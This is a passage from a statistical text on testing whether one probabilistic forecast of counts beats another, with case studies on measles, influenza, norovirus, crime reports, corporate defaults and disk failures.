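*Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* applies both tests to its rolling forecasts of measles. The mean log score of the model with random effects was 0.008 worse than that of the basic model. The p-value was 0.87 in the permutation test and 0.85 in the t-test, and the t-test result implies a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.08 to 0.09. The comparison uses 221 forecasts, one for each of 17 districts in each of 13 weeks. Since an outbreak can affect several districts in the same week,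 the 221 scores are probably not independent. Averaging over the districts first and testing the 13 weekly means would be more cautious.

With more data, a permutation test can clearly distinguish between models. *A Comparison between Markov Switching Zero-inflated and Hurdle Models* reports tests on simulated disease counts for 159 districts of Rio de Janeiro. The hurdle model treats every 0 as absence of the disease, while the zero-inflated model also allows for undetected cases. The simulation varied the share of cases reported.

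| Share of cases reported | Model with better one-step forecasts | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Hurdle | 0.0000155 |
| 80% | Hurdle | 0.002 |
| 60% | No clear difference | 0.18 |
| 10% | Zero-inflated | 0.0000038 |

These p-values are for the ranked probability score, but the log scores led to the same conclusions. The pattern is what we would expect from the models' assumptions. Each test covers more than 6,000 forecasts and could detect a small difference, so the p-values do not measure how large the differences are.

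Autocorrelation makes the permutation test's p-values too small, unless the analyst reverses the signs of whole blocks of neighbouring periods together. The test also assumes that, if the models are equally good, a difference of 2 is as likely as a difference of −2. This assumption can fail even when two models have the same expected score, because log score differences are often skewed. A model with a thin tail, for example, may gain a little in most periods and lose a lot in a few.

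### Best parameters or estimated parameters

An analyst comparing expected scores may want to know which model would forecast better if its best parameter values were known. West (1996) developed the theory for this question, treating estimation error as an extra source of uncertainty about the answer. The analyst may instead want to know which procedure forecasts better in practice, including the errors from estimating its parameters from a limited number of counts. Giacomini and White (2006) proposed tests for this second question, and Amisano and Giacomini (2007) developed a version for log scores.

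A model that scores better with the best parameters can forecast worse when its parameters are estimated from few counts. For example, including a parameter for the effect of last month's cases might improve the expected score by 0.01 if its best value were known, but estimating it from only the last 20 counts lowers the expected score by about 0.025. A health department that re-fits its model to 20 counts would therefore forecast better without the parameter, but an epidemiologist should not conclude from this that last month's cases have no effect on this month's.

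Comparing procedures requires a limited estimation window. With a moving window of 20 counts, the loss from estimation stays near 0.025 however long the comparison lasts, so the expected difference keeps the same meaning. With an expanding window, this loss shrinks towards 0, so a long comparison gradually becomes one between models with their best parameters. A fixed fit also limits the data used for estimation, but the result depends on a single set of estimates. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, note that Giacomini and White's test allows conditions to change over time, but restricts forecasters to a fixed window and assumes that observations far apart are nearly independent.

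An analyst who re-fits on an expanding window can still report the mean difference and its standard error. These summarize the two procedures' average performance as the fitting data grew from half the series to nearly all of it. For models of different kinds, such as INAR and INGARCH, the change in estimation error as the window expands is usually small compared with the random variation.

Giacomini and White's approach can also show which procedure is better under particular conditions, such as after a month with many cases. Henzi and Ziegel stress that the forecaster must know whether the condition holds when making the forecast. Comparing scores only in months when the count turned out to be high would favour a model that always forecasts too many cases.

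### When one model contains the other

The standard test can fail for nested models, where the smaller model is a special case of the larger. Suppose an analyst adds last month's count to a Poisson model, but the true mean does not depend on it. The best value of the extra parameter is then 0, which makes the two models' forecasts identical. The score differences and their variance are all 0, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic becomes 0/0.

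With estimated parameters, the differences are not exactly 0, but only because of estimation error. In an expanding window, the mean difference and its standard error shrink together, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution even in a very long series. In the earlier calculation for a surplus parameter, with half the series held out, the larger model has the better mean score 21% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the ratio were centred on 0. A test with the usual critical values therefore finds a useless parameter significant too rarely, and it also misses some useful ones.

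Comparing a Poisson with a negative binomial model is also complicated by the fact that the Poisson is the limit of the negative binomial as its size parameter goes to infinity. In a long series of true Poisson counts, the maximum likelihood estimate of the size is infinite about half the time. The two forecasts are then identical, as they would have been at every step of the eight-count example.

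A moving window usually avoids the 0/0 problem because estimation error never disappears, but the test then compares forecasting procedures rather than models with their best parameters. Econometricians have also derived special critical values for nested models. If the analyst only wants to know whether the parameter belongs in the model, the earlier arguments for full-sample tests apply.

### Comparing many models

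If ten models were equally good, testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false findings on average. Comparing nine models with one benchmark is safer, but the chance of at least one false finding would still be 37% if the nine tests were independent.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, limits this risk. The analyst starts with all the models and proceeds as follows:

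1. Test whether all the remaining models have the same expected score.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the model whose mean score is worst relative to its standard error.
3. Repeat until the test no longer rejects.

In a long series, the models that remain include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The analyst finds the critical values by resampling blocks of periods, which preserves the autocorrelation, and keeping all the models' scores for a period together, which preserves the pairing.

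If the data contain little information, most of the models remain in the set. This is more useful than choosing a single best model that another year of data might replace. But a model can also remain because its scores are erratic, so being in the set doesn't prove that a model is good. The procedure also cannot account for models that the analyst tried on the same held-out counts and dropped before the comparison.

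### Checking the scores as they arrive

Tests with a fixed sample size assume that the analyst chose the number of forecasts in advance, a point that Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) also make about calibration tests in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. But a health department that scores its models every week will be tempted to check the result early and stop once it is significant. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel with 600 forecasts of yes-or-no events, a t-test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave a false significant result 12% of the time when the analyst also checked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts.

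One proposal is to use e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet. If the ticket seller's probabilities in the earlier example are true, the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds his starting amount, and the chance that his actual wealth ever reaches 20 times that amount is at most 1/20, however often anyone checks. An analyst can therefore stop as soon as the bettor's wealth reaches that level and reject the seller's forecasts at the 5% level.

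With log scores, the bettor's wealth is the exponential of the total score difference. The table shows this wealth in the eight-count example for a bettor who starts with 1 and bets according to the geometric model at prices set by the Poisson model.

| Held-out count | Score difference | Running total | Bettor's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −0.85 | 0.43 |
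| 10 | 2.61 | 1.77 | 5.84 |

The final wealth of 5.84 is well below 20, which would require a total difference of log 20, or 3.0. Even a wealth of 20 would refute only the claim that the Poisson forecasts are the true distributions. It would not show that the geometric model has the better expected score.

Henzi and Ziegel's e-values compare two forecasters directly, but only for yes-or-no events, such as whether a count exceeds a threshold. They test the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every period. Choe and Ramdas object that few people would believe this claim to begin with. If a forecaster is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day, the claim that the rival is at least as good every day is false. A powerful test will reject it, even though the rival is the better forecaster overall.

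Choe and Ramdas therefore test the average difference. Their approach and Henzi and Ziegel's gave very different results when comparing a statistical model with a simpler version of it on one-day-ahead forecasts of rain in Brussels. Henzi and Ziegel's e-value was above 100 against the claim that the simpler version was at least as good every day. Choe and Ramdas's e-value was 1.08 against the claim that it was at least as good on average, which is almost no evidence. The two models' mean Brier scores were 0.117 and 0.118.

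Choe and Ramdas also construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average difference at their respective times with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They used it to compare forecasts of 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight with those from betting odds. From about the 10,000th game, the sequence favoured the odds. Intervals that allow for repeated checking are wider than ordinary ones, so an analyst who can fix the number of forecasts in advance has more power with a standard test.

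These methods are hard to apply to counts mainly because they need a limit on the score difference, and the log score has none. Capping the penalty provides a limit but makes the score improper. Choe and Ramdas give a rescaled log score for yes-or-no events and a large-sample approximation for other cases, but describe the general problem as open. The ranked probability score is easier to use because the largest possible difference between two forecasts' scores depends only on the forecasts, so the analyst can calculate it before the count arrives. A variant of Choe and Ramdas's method allows limits that change over time, provided they stay below a fixed ceiling.

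*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) develops a confidence sequence for forecasts whose scores differ mainly when an outcome falls outside the forecast range. In the words of its subtitle, "the number of exceedances is the sample size". The same applies to two count models that differ mainly in their tails, so a hundred months of ordinary counts provide little evidence about which model's tail is correct.

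### Plotting the running total

A plot of the running total of score differences shows when one model gained its advantage. A steady slope means the model was better throughout, while a flat line with one jump means the advantage came from a single episode. In the eight-count example, the Poisson model leads until the last count. In the example with the mistyped 40, the line moves steadily in the Poisson model's favour until the last period, then jumps back past its starting point.

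The Diebold–Mariano test gives some protection against a single jump. When one difference is much larger than all the others, the ratio of the mean to its standard error is at most about 1, however large that difference is. With the mistyped 40, the ratio is about 0.4. An episode that lasts ten or twenty periods is more likely to mislead, because the simple formula treats it as ten or twenty independent successes.

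Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, use such plots for continuous data. They forecast 20 quarterly US economic series with eight versions of a new model and a benchmark, refitting the models every quarter on an expanding window. They also applied the Diebold–Mariano test and the model confidence set. When the financial crisis began in 2008, most of the new versions at first fell behind the benchmark on log score, but for most of the series the paper focuses on, the new versions overtook it within a few quarters.

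Their squared errors can vary greatly with the period chosen. For the federal funds rate, one of the new versions had a squared error 32% above the benchmark's in normal quarters, but 57% below it in 2008–09 and 46% below it in 2020–21. An average over all quarters would describe none of these periods well. Someone choosing a model for the next quarter would need to consider whether a crisis is likely.

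Readers can also see patterns in a running total that are only chance. If the differences are independent, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the total after 120 forecasts has a standard deviation of 5.5, and it often drifts in one direction for long stretches. A band of two standard deviations around 0, which widens with the square root of the number of forecasts, helps the reader judge the slope.

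Neither the plot nor the test can show the effect of an event that did not occur. In the earlier hospital example, forecast B has the better expected log score because forecast A understates the 1% weekly chance of an outbreak. There is a 13% chance of no outbreak in 200 weeks. In that case, the running total typically moves steadily in A's favour and A finishes about 2.2 standard errors ahead, so the test significantly favours the worse forecast. A single outbreak would have moved the total by 4.6 towards B, more than A gains on average in 140 ordinary weeks.

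## What comparisons on real count series have found

Most published comparisons of count models cover a single series and a few models. They show how large the differences in mean log score are in practice and how easily a ranking can change with the design of the test.

### Crime reports in Blacktown

Gorgi compared four INAR models on the monthly number of offensive conduct reports in Blacktown, Australia, from January 1995 to December 2014. The models combine either Poisson or negative binomial arrivals with a survival probability that is either constant or changes over time. He started with the first 140 months and forecast the remaining 100 with an expanding window.

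| Arrivals | Survival probability | Mean squared error, one month ahead | Mean squared error, six months ahead | Log-likelihood, fit to all 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | Changing | 15.77 | 21.23 | −662.9 |
| Negative binomial | Constant | 16.51 | 23.72 | −669.0 |
| Poisson | Changing | 16.33 | 21.52 | −695.0 |
| Poisson | Constant | 17.00 | 23.78 | −714.6 |

The negative binomial model with a changing survival probability had the best mean log score for one-month-ahead forecasts, 2.73. Both negative binomial models scored better than both Poisson models, and allowing the survival probability to change improved the score with either distribution.

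The log-likelihoods don't measure forecasts, but they suggest how much each feature contributes. Replacing Poisson arrivals with negative binomial ones raises the log-likelihood by 0.13 to 0.19 per month, while letting the survival probability change raises it by only 0.03 to 0.08. The arrival distribution matters so much because the variance of the counts is 24.3, which is 2.6 times their mean.

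For squared error, the changing survival probability matters more than the negative binomial distribution. It reduces the error by about 4% one month ahead and about 10% six months ahead, while the negative binomial distribution reduces it by about 3% one month ahead and at most 1.4% six months ahead.

Leisen, Mena and colleagues (2018), in *On a flexible construction of a negative binomial model*, scored another model on the same 100 months. In their model, as in an INAR model, some of last month's count survives into this month, but the number of new arrivals tends to rise with the number of survivors. The model has three constant parameters, while Gorgi's best model has five. The table gives both papers' log scores as penalties.

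| Months ahead | Log score, Gorgi's best model | Log score, Leisen and colleagues | Squared error, Gorgi's best model | Squared error, Leisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.731 | 15.77 | 15.46 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 2.797 | 20.15 | 17.63 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.857 | 20.56 | 19.79 |
| 4 | 2.85 | 2.873 | 21.51 | 21.14 |

One month ahead, the two models have the same log score to the two decimals that Gorgi reports. At longer horizons, neither has a consistently better log score, but the simpler model always has the lower squared error. Its estimates imply that each additional report last month raises this month's expected count by 0.50, compared with 0.40 in Gorgi's negative binomial model with constant survival. A model with constant parameters can therefore match the forecasts of one with a changing survival probability on this series, so the case for the extra flexibility is weaker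 than it appears from Gorgi's four models alone.

Neither paper tests whether the held-out differences are larger than chance would produce. Reports were unusually frequent around 2002 and around 2010, and only the second period is in the held-out data, so much of the apparent benefit of a changing survival probability could come from that one episode. Gorgi also used the autocorrelation and variance of all 240 months to decide which models to try. His results for the last 100 months were already available when Leisen and colleagues used the series, so those months were no longer unseen data.

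### Influenza-like illness in Switzerland

Held and Meyer compared six ways of forecasting weekly cases of influenza-like illness in Switzerland. The series covers 887 weeks from 2000 to 2016, and they held out the last 213. An online supplement from HIDDA.forecasting adds a tscount model for the same weeks. The last column of the table covers forecasts made each December, in four seasons, for the next 30 weeks.

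| Method | Root mean squared error, one week ahead | Mean log score, one week ahead | Mean log score, up to 30 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| hhh4 (negative binomial, from the surveillance package) | 1,769 | 7.71 | 9.25 |
| glarma (another negative binomial model with autoregression) | 2,450 | 7.71 | 9.12 |
| ARIMA, fitted to log counts | 2,287 | 7.73 | 8.88 |
| kcde (a kernel density method) | 1,963 | 7.80 | not calculated |
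| tscount (negative binomial) | not reported | 7.88 | not reported |
| prophet (Facebook's forecasting tool), fitted to log counts | 5,614 | 8.03 | 8.91 |
| Historical average for the calendar week | 5,010 | 8.06 | 8.86 |

The first two models have the same mean log score, although glarma's root mean squared error is 38% higher. Squared error depends mostly on the weeks with the most cases, when even a good forecast can miss by thousands. The log score accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. In the tscount model, for example, the standard deviation of a forecast is about 53% of its mean, so an expected count of 20,000 has a standard deviation of more than 10,000. If glarma's larger errors occurred mainly in weeks with many cases, they would have worsened its log score only slightly. Prophet also had a larger squared error than the historical average but a slightly better log score.

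The difference between hhh4 and tscount, 0.17, is larger than the difference between hhh4 and the ARIMA model, even though hhh4 and tscount both use a negative binomial distribution. The hhh4 model represents the seasons with a sine and cosine wave, while the tscount model uses the expected count 52 weeks earlier. The estimated weight on that term is 0.04, with a confidence interval that includes 0, so the tscount model hardly uses the time of year except for a Christmas effect. This probably explains part of the gap, and another tscount specification might have done better.

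The tscount model's disadvantage comes from its typical weeks rather than from a few very bad ones. Its median weekly score was 7.82, against 7.66 for the ARIMA model, and its lower and upper quartiles were also worse. Its worst weekly score was 11.39, better than the ARIMA model's worst of 12.63.

#### How the models of log counts were scored

HIDDA.forecasting's *Forecasting Swiss ILI counts using forecast::auto.arima* shows that the ARIMA score includes the change-of-variable term, so it is comparable with the count models' scores. The model forecasts a normal distribution for the log count, and the code evaluates the corresponding log-normal density at the observed count. As a check, the code also scores a version of the forecast that gives a probability to each whole number. The mean score is again 7.73 because the density barely changes between neighbouring integers when counts are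 this large.

The log-likelihoods that the software prints for the two models can't be compared directly, because the ARIMA value is for the log counts and the tscount value is for the counts themselves. For fits to the whole series, they are −597.6 for ARIMA and −6,982 for tscount, or penalties of 0.67 and 7.87 per week. Converting the ARIMA penalty to the scale of the counts adds the average log count, about 7, which raises it to about 7.7, close to the tscount value. An analyst who compared the printed AIC values, 1,213 and 13,979, would wrongly conclude that the ARIMA model fitted much better.

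#### Calibration and longer horizons

The models with the best log scores did not have the flattest PIT histograms. Held and Meyer found no clear evidence of miscalibration in any of the one-week forecasts, but the histograms for hhh4, glarma, ARIMA and the historical average peaked in the lowest bin, which suggests that these forecasts were somewhat too narrow or too high. Prophet's histogram had no such peak, but its log score was 0.32 worse than that of the best models.

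For forecasts up to 30 weeks ahead, the historical average moves from last place to first and hhh4 from joint first to last. Recent counts are of little use that far ahead, while the historical average still has the usual seasonal pattern. But this result depends on only four winters, and a fifth could easily change the order. The ARIMA model's mean score varied between seasons from 8.32 to 9.16, and that difference of 0.84 is more than twice the 0.39 between the best and worst methods.

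Held and Meyer describe the Diebold–Mariano test but do not report one for these scores. The forms of the ARIMA and tscount models both came from fits to the whole series. According to Held and Meyer's package manual, the case numbers are estimates from a reporting system. They received these estimates in January 2017, so a forecaster in 2013 might have had different figures for the most recent weeks.

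### Norovirus in Berlin

In a smaller comparison in the same chapter by Held and Meyer, the model with the best AIC does not forecast best. They fitted four models to four seasons of norovirus cases in six age groups, then scored 312 one-week forecasts over a fifth season. The models differ only in how they assume infections pass between age groups.

| Assumed contact between age groups | AIC, first four seasons | Mean log score, fifth season |
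|---|---|---|
| As measured in a contact survey | 6,051 | 2.399 |
| The same for all groups | 6,132 | 2.420 |
| None | 6,055 | 2.385 |
| As in the survey, with an adjustment estimated from the data | 6,035 | 2.391 |

The adjusted model has the best AIC by 16, but the model with no contact between age groups has the best held-out score. The two models' held-out scores differ by 0.006 per forecast, or about 2 in total.

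Held and Meyer then fitted all four models to the full five seasons and split each log-likelihood by season. The model without contact between age groups did better than the adjusted model only in 2015/16, the season used for the test, and the adjusted model led in the other four by 0.03 to 5.9. The held-out result therefore seems specific to 2015/16, and holding out a different season might well have favoured the adjusted model. The test is a poor basis for concluding that age groups do not infect each other.

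### Measles in north-west Germany

*Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* uses weekly measles cases from 17 districts in 2001 and 2002. It scores three models on the 13 weeks of the second quarter of 2002. The basic model has seven parameters. The power-law model has ten and adds vaccination coverage, population size and infections from more distant districts. The random-effects model also includes three adjustments for each district.

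| Model | Log score, parameters from the whole series | Log score, re-fitted each week | Ranked probability score, re-fitted | Squared error, re-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.748 | 5.40 |
| Power law | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.765 | 5.87 |
| Random effects | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.763 | 7.08 |

When the parameters are estimated from the whole series, the random-effects model leads by 0.08. When each forecast uses only earlier data, its score worsens by 0.10 and the basic model ranks first. The power-law model's score worsens by 0.04 and the basic model's by 0.01, so the scores of more complex models worsen more. The first-place model changes in the same way under the Dawid–Sebastiani score and the two other measures in the table.

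AIC also clearly favoured the more complex model. On the whole series it was 1,882 for the power-law model and 1,957 for the basic one. Yet the power-law model forecast worse in the test quarter, even though the package's developers had selected its terms using all the data, including that quarter.

The comparison is only weak evidence that the basic model is best. Its lead over the random-effects model was far from significant in both the permutation test and the t-test. The test period covers one quarter, and the first forecasts used only about 15 months of data. The epidemic peaked in the second quarter of 2001 but in the first quarter of 2002. All three models then tended to forecast too many cases, probably because the data they were fitted to included only one full year. With ten years of data, the district adjustments might have been worth estimating.

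### Corporate defaults

The log score and the ranked probability score also disagreed in a comparison of corporate default forecasts. Mori and Hisakado (2026), in *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Multi-Sector Default Count Data Generates Posterior-Implied Copulas*, studied monthly corporate defaults in 13 sectors from January 1981 to September 2021. They forecast the number of defaults over the next 12 months, using moving windows of 120 and 240 months.

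Their one-factor model has an unobserved state of the credit market that changes slowly and affects all sectors. The two-factor model adds a second state that shifts risk between sectors. They compared both with a beta-binomial model that has a constant default rate in each sector. The table gives the log scores as penalties, so lower is better for both measures.

| Forecast of | Window | Log score: constant rate | Log score: one factor | Log score: two factors | Ranked probability score: constant rate | Ranked probability score: one factor | Ranked probability score: two factors |
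|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sector | 120 months | 3.134 | 2.865 | 2.899 | 3.094 | 2.710 | 2.683 |
| Each sector | 240 months | 3.754 | 3.107 | 3.189 | 3.763 | 3.341 | 3.252 |
| All sectors together | 120 months | 5.983 | 5.369 | 5.884 | 32.04 | 20.74 | 21.20 |
| All sectors together | 240 months | 6.066 | 5.798 | 5.042 | 36.26 | 23.53 | 23.70 |

For individual sectors, the one-factor model has the better log score and the two-factor model has the better ranked probability score, with either window. For all sectors together and a window of 240 months, the reverse is true. Mori and Hisakado conclude that whether the second factor helps depends on the scoring rule. Both factor models beat the constant-rate model on every measure in the table, even though Mori and Hisakado gave the constant-rate model an advantage by choosing its window after seeing the results.

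The log scores for all sectors together are hard to interpret. The one-factor model leads by 0.52 with the shorter window, and the two-factor model leads by 0.76 with the longer one, while their ranked probability scores never differ by more than about 2%. After the first 240 months, the data contain only about 20 separate years. A lead of 0.76 over 20 forecasts is about 15 in total, and one or two years of unusually many defaults could produce it. The two windows also have different test periods, so the change in ranking may not be due to window length. The log scores come from 2,000 simulated draws per forecast, which probably adds some noise to them. The paper gives no significance test for the difference between the two models.

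A fourth model in the study, a binomial with a constant rate, had mean log scores of 143 and 171 for the total, and none of its 90% intervals contained the outcome. The model appears to have mistakenly forecast a monthly total for a yearly target. Its forecasts with the shorter window had a typical standard deviation of 2.35, which for a binomial with small probabilities implies a mean of about 5.5, and the data average about five defaults a month and 60 a year. Its scores are therefore not evidence about constant-rate binomial forecasts in general.

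### Disk failures

Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, forecast failures among about 500,000 hard disks belonging to the storage company Backblaze. For each year from 2018 to 2026, they fitted their models to all earlier data and forecast that year's failures. Only the first half of 2026 was available. The nine test periods contain 24,975 failures.

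Amer and Long grouped the failures by drive model, month and age, and scored the joint probability of all the counts in each test period. They took the disks' operating time in that period as known, so the models had to forecast failure rates but not the size of the fleet. The table gives total log scores for five versions of a Bayesian model, written as penalties, so lower is better. A "shock" makes one year unusually good or bad for one drive model, while a "year effect" changes the failure rate of the whole fleet.

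| Version | Total log score | Forecast failures divided by actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 29,153 | 1.00 |
| Shocks, no year effect | 27,129 | 1.38 |
| Shocks, independent year effects | 27,115 | 2.64 |
| Shocks, year effect follows a random walk | 27,103 | 1.24 |
| Shocks, random walk with a trend | 27,103 | 1.01 |

Adding shocks and a year effect with a trend improved the total by 2,050, or 4.7 times the standard error of the improvement, with gains in all nine periods. Nearly all of the improvement came from the shocks; the year effect added only 26. Without annual variation, the forecasts were far too narrow. On 169 combinations of drive model and year with plenty of data, their 95% intervals contained only 44% of the observed counts, compared with 92% once the model allowed for both kinds of variation.

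The log score hardly distinguished between the versions with shocks, although their forecasts of the number of failures were very different. The version with independent year effects forecast 2.64 times the actual number, yet its total log score was only 12 worse than that of the best version, the random walk. This is probably because it gives some probability to extremely bad years, which greatly raise the mean of the forecast but take little probability away from ordinary outcomes. The random walk scored better in all nine periods, and the difference was 11.4 times its standard error. Statistical significance was therefore a poor guide to how much the choice of version mattered to someone ordering replacement disks.

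Letting each drive model wear out at its own rate improved the log score further but made the forecast totals much worse. The forecast medians added up to 1.50 to 1.73 times the actual number of failures, compared with 0.96 times for the statistical model with a common wear-out pattern and a trend. Amer and Long recommend against using the more flexible versions to forecast failure counts.

An earlier model with separate wear-out rates did far worse, forecasting 4,471,820 failures for 2019 when 2,048 occurred. Of the forecast failures, 4,470,180 were for one Toshiba drive model, which had only eight failures in the training data and nine in 2019. The penalty for that year was about 4.47 million, too large for any performance in other years to offset. Yet the model had a better log score than a simpler alternative in five of the nine periods. Excluding 2019, its total score was worse by 531,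 with a standard error of 794, so the other years do not show which model is better.

Nine periods are few for estimating a standard error, and Amer and Long also used them to develop their models. Developing the models on the same periods is unlikely to explain the large benefit of shocks, but it could explain the small differences between year effects. All the data come from one company, which also decides when to remove a disk that it expects to fail.

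### Patterns across the studies

Allowing for enough variation has usually improved models more than refining the expected count. In the measles data, replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial lowered the basic model's AIC from 2,479 to 1,957 with one extra parameter. The three parameters that turned the basic model into the power-law model lowered it by only another 75. The Blacktown and disk comparisons show the same pattern. The Swiss influenza comparison is different because all the leading methods already allowed for large variation, and they differed mainly in how they used recent weeks and the season.

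When the models use suitable distributions, the best ones often have very similar mean log scores. The top two scores are equal to two decimal places for the Blacktown series and for influenza one week ahead. They differ by 0.006 for norovirus, 0.01 for measles and 0.03 for defaults by sector with the shorter window.

Few of these comparisons had enough forecasts to detect such differences. The measles t-test implies that the score differences between two models had a standard deviation of about 0.63. If the same were true of the Swiss forecasts, the standard error over 213 weeks would be about 0.04, even without autocorrelation. That is much smaller than the lead of 0.35 over the historical average, but larger than the lead of 0.02 over the ARIMA model. A difference of 0.02 would reach twice its standard error only after about 4,000 weekly forecasts, or 76 years of data.
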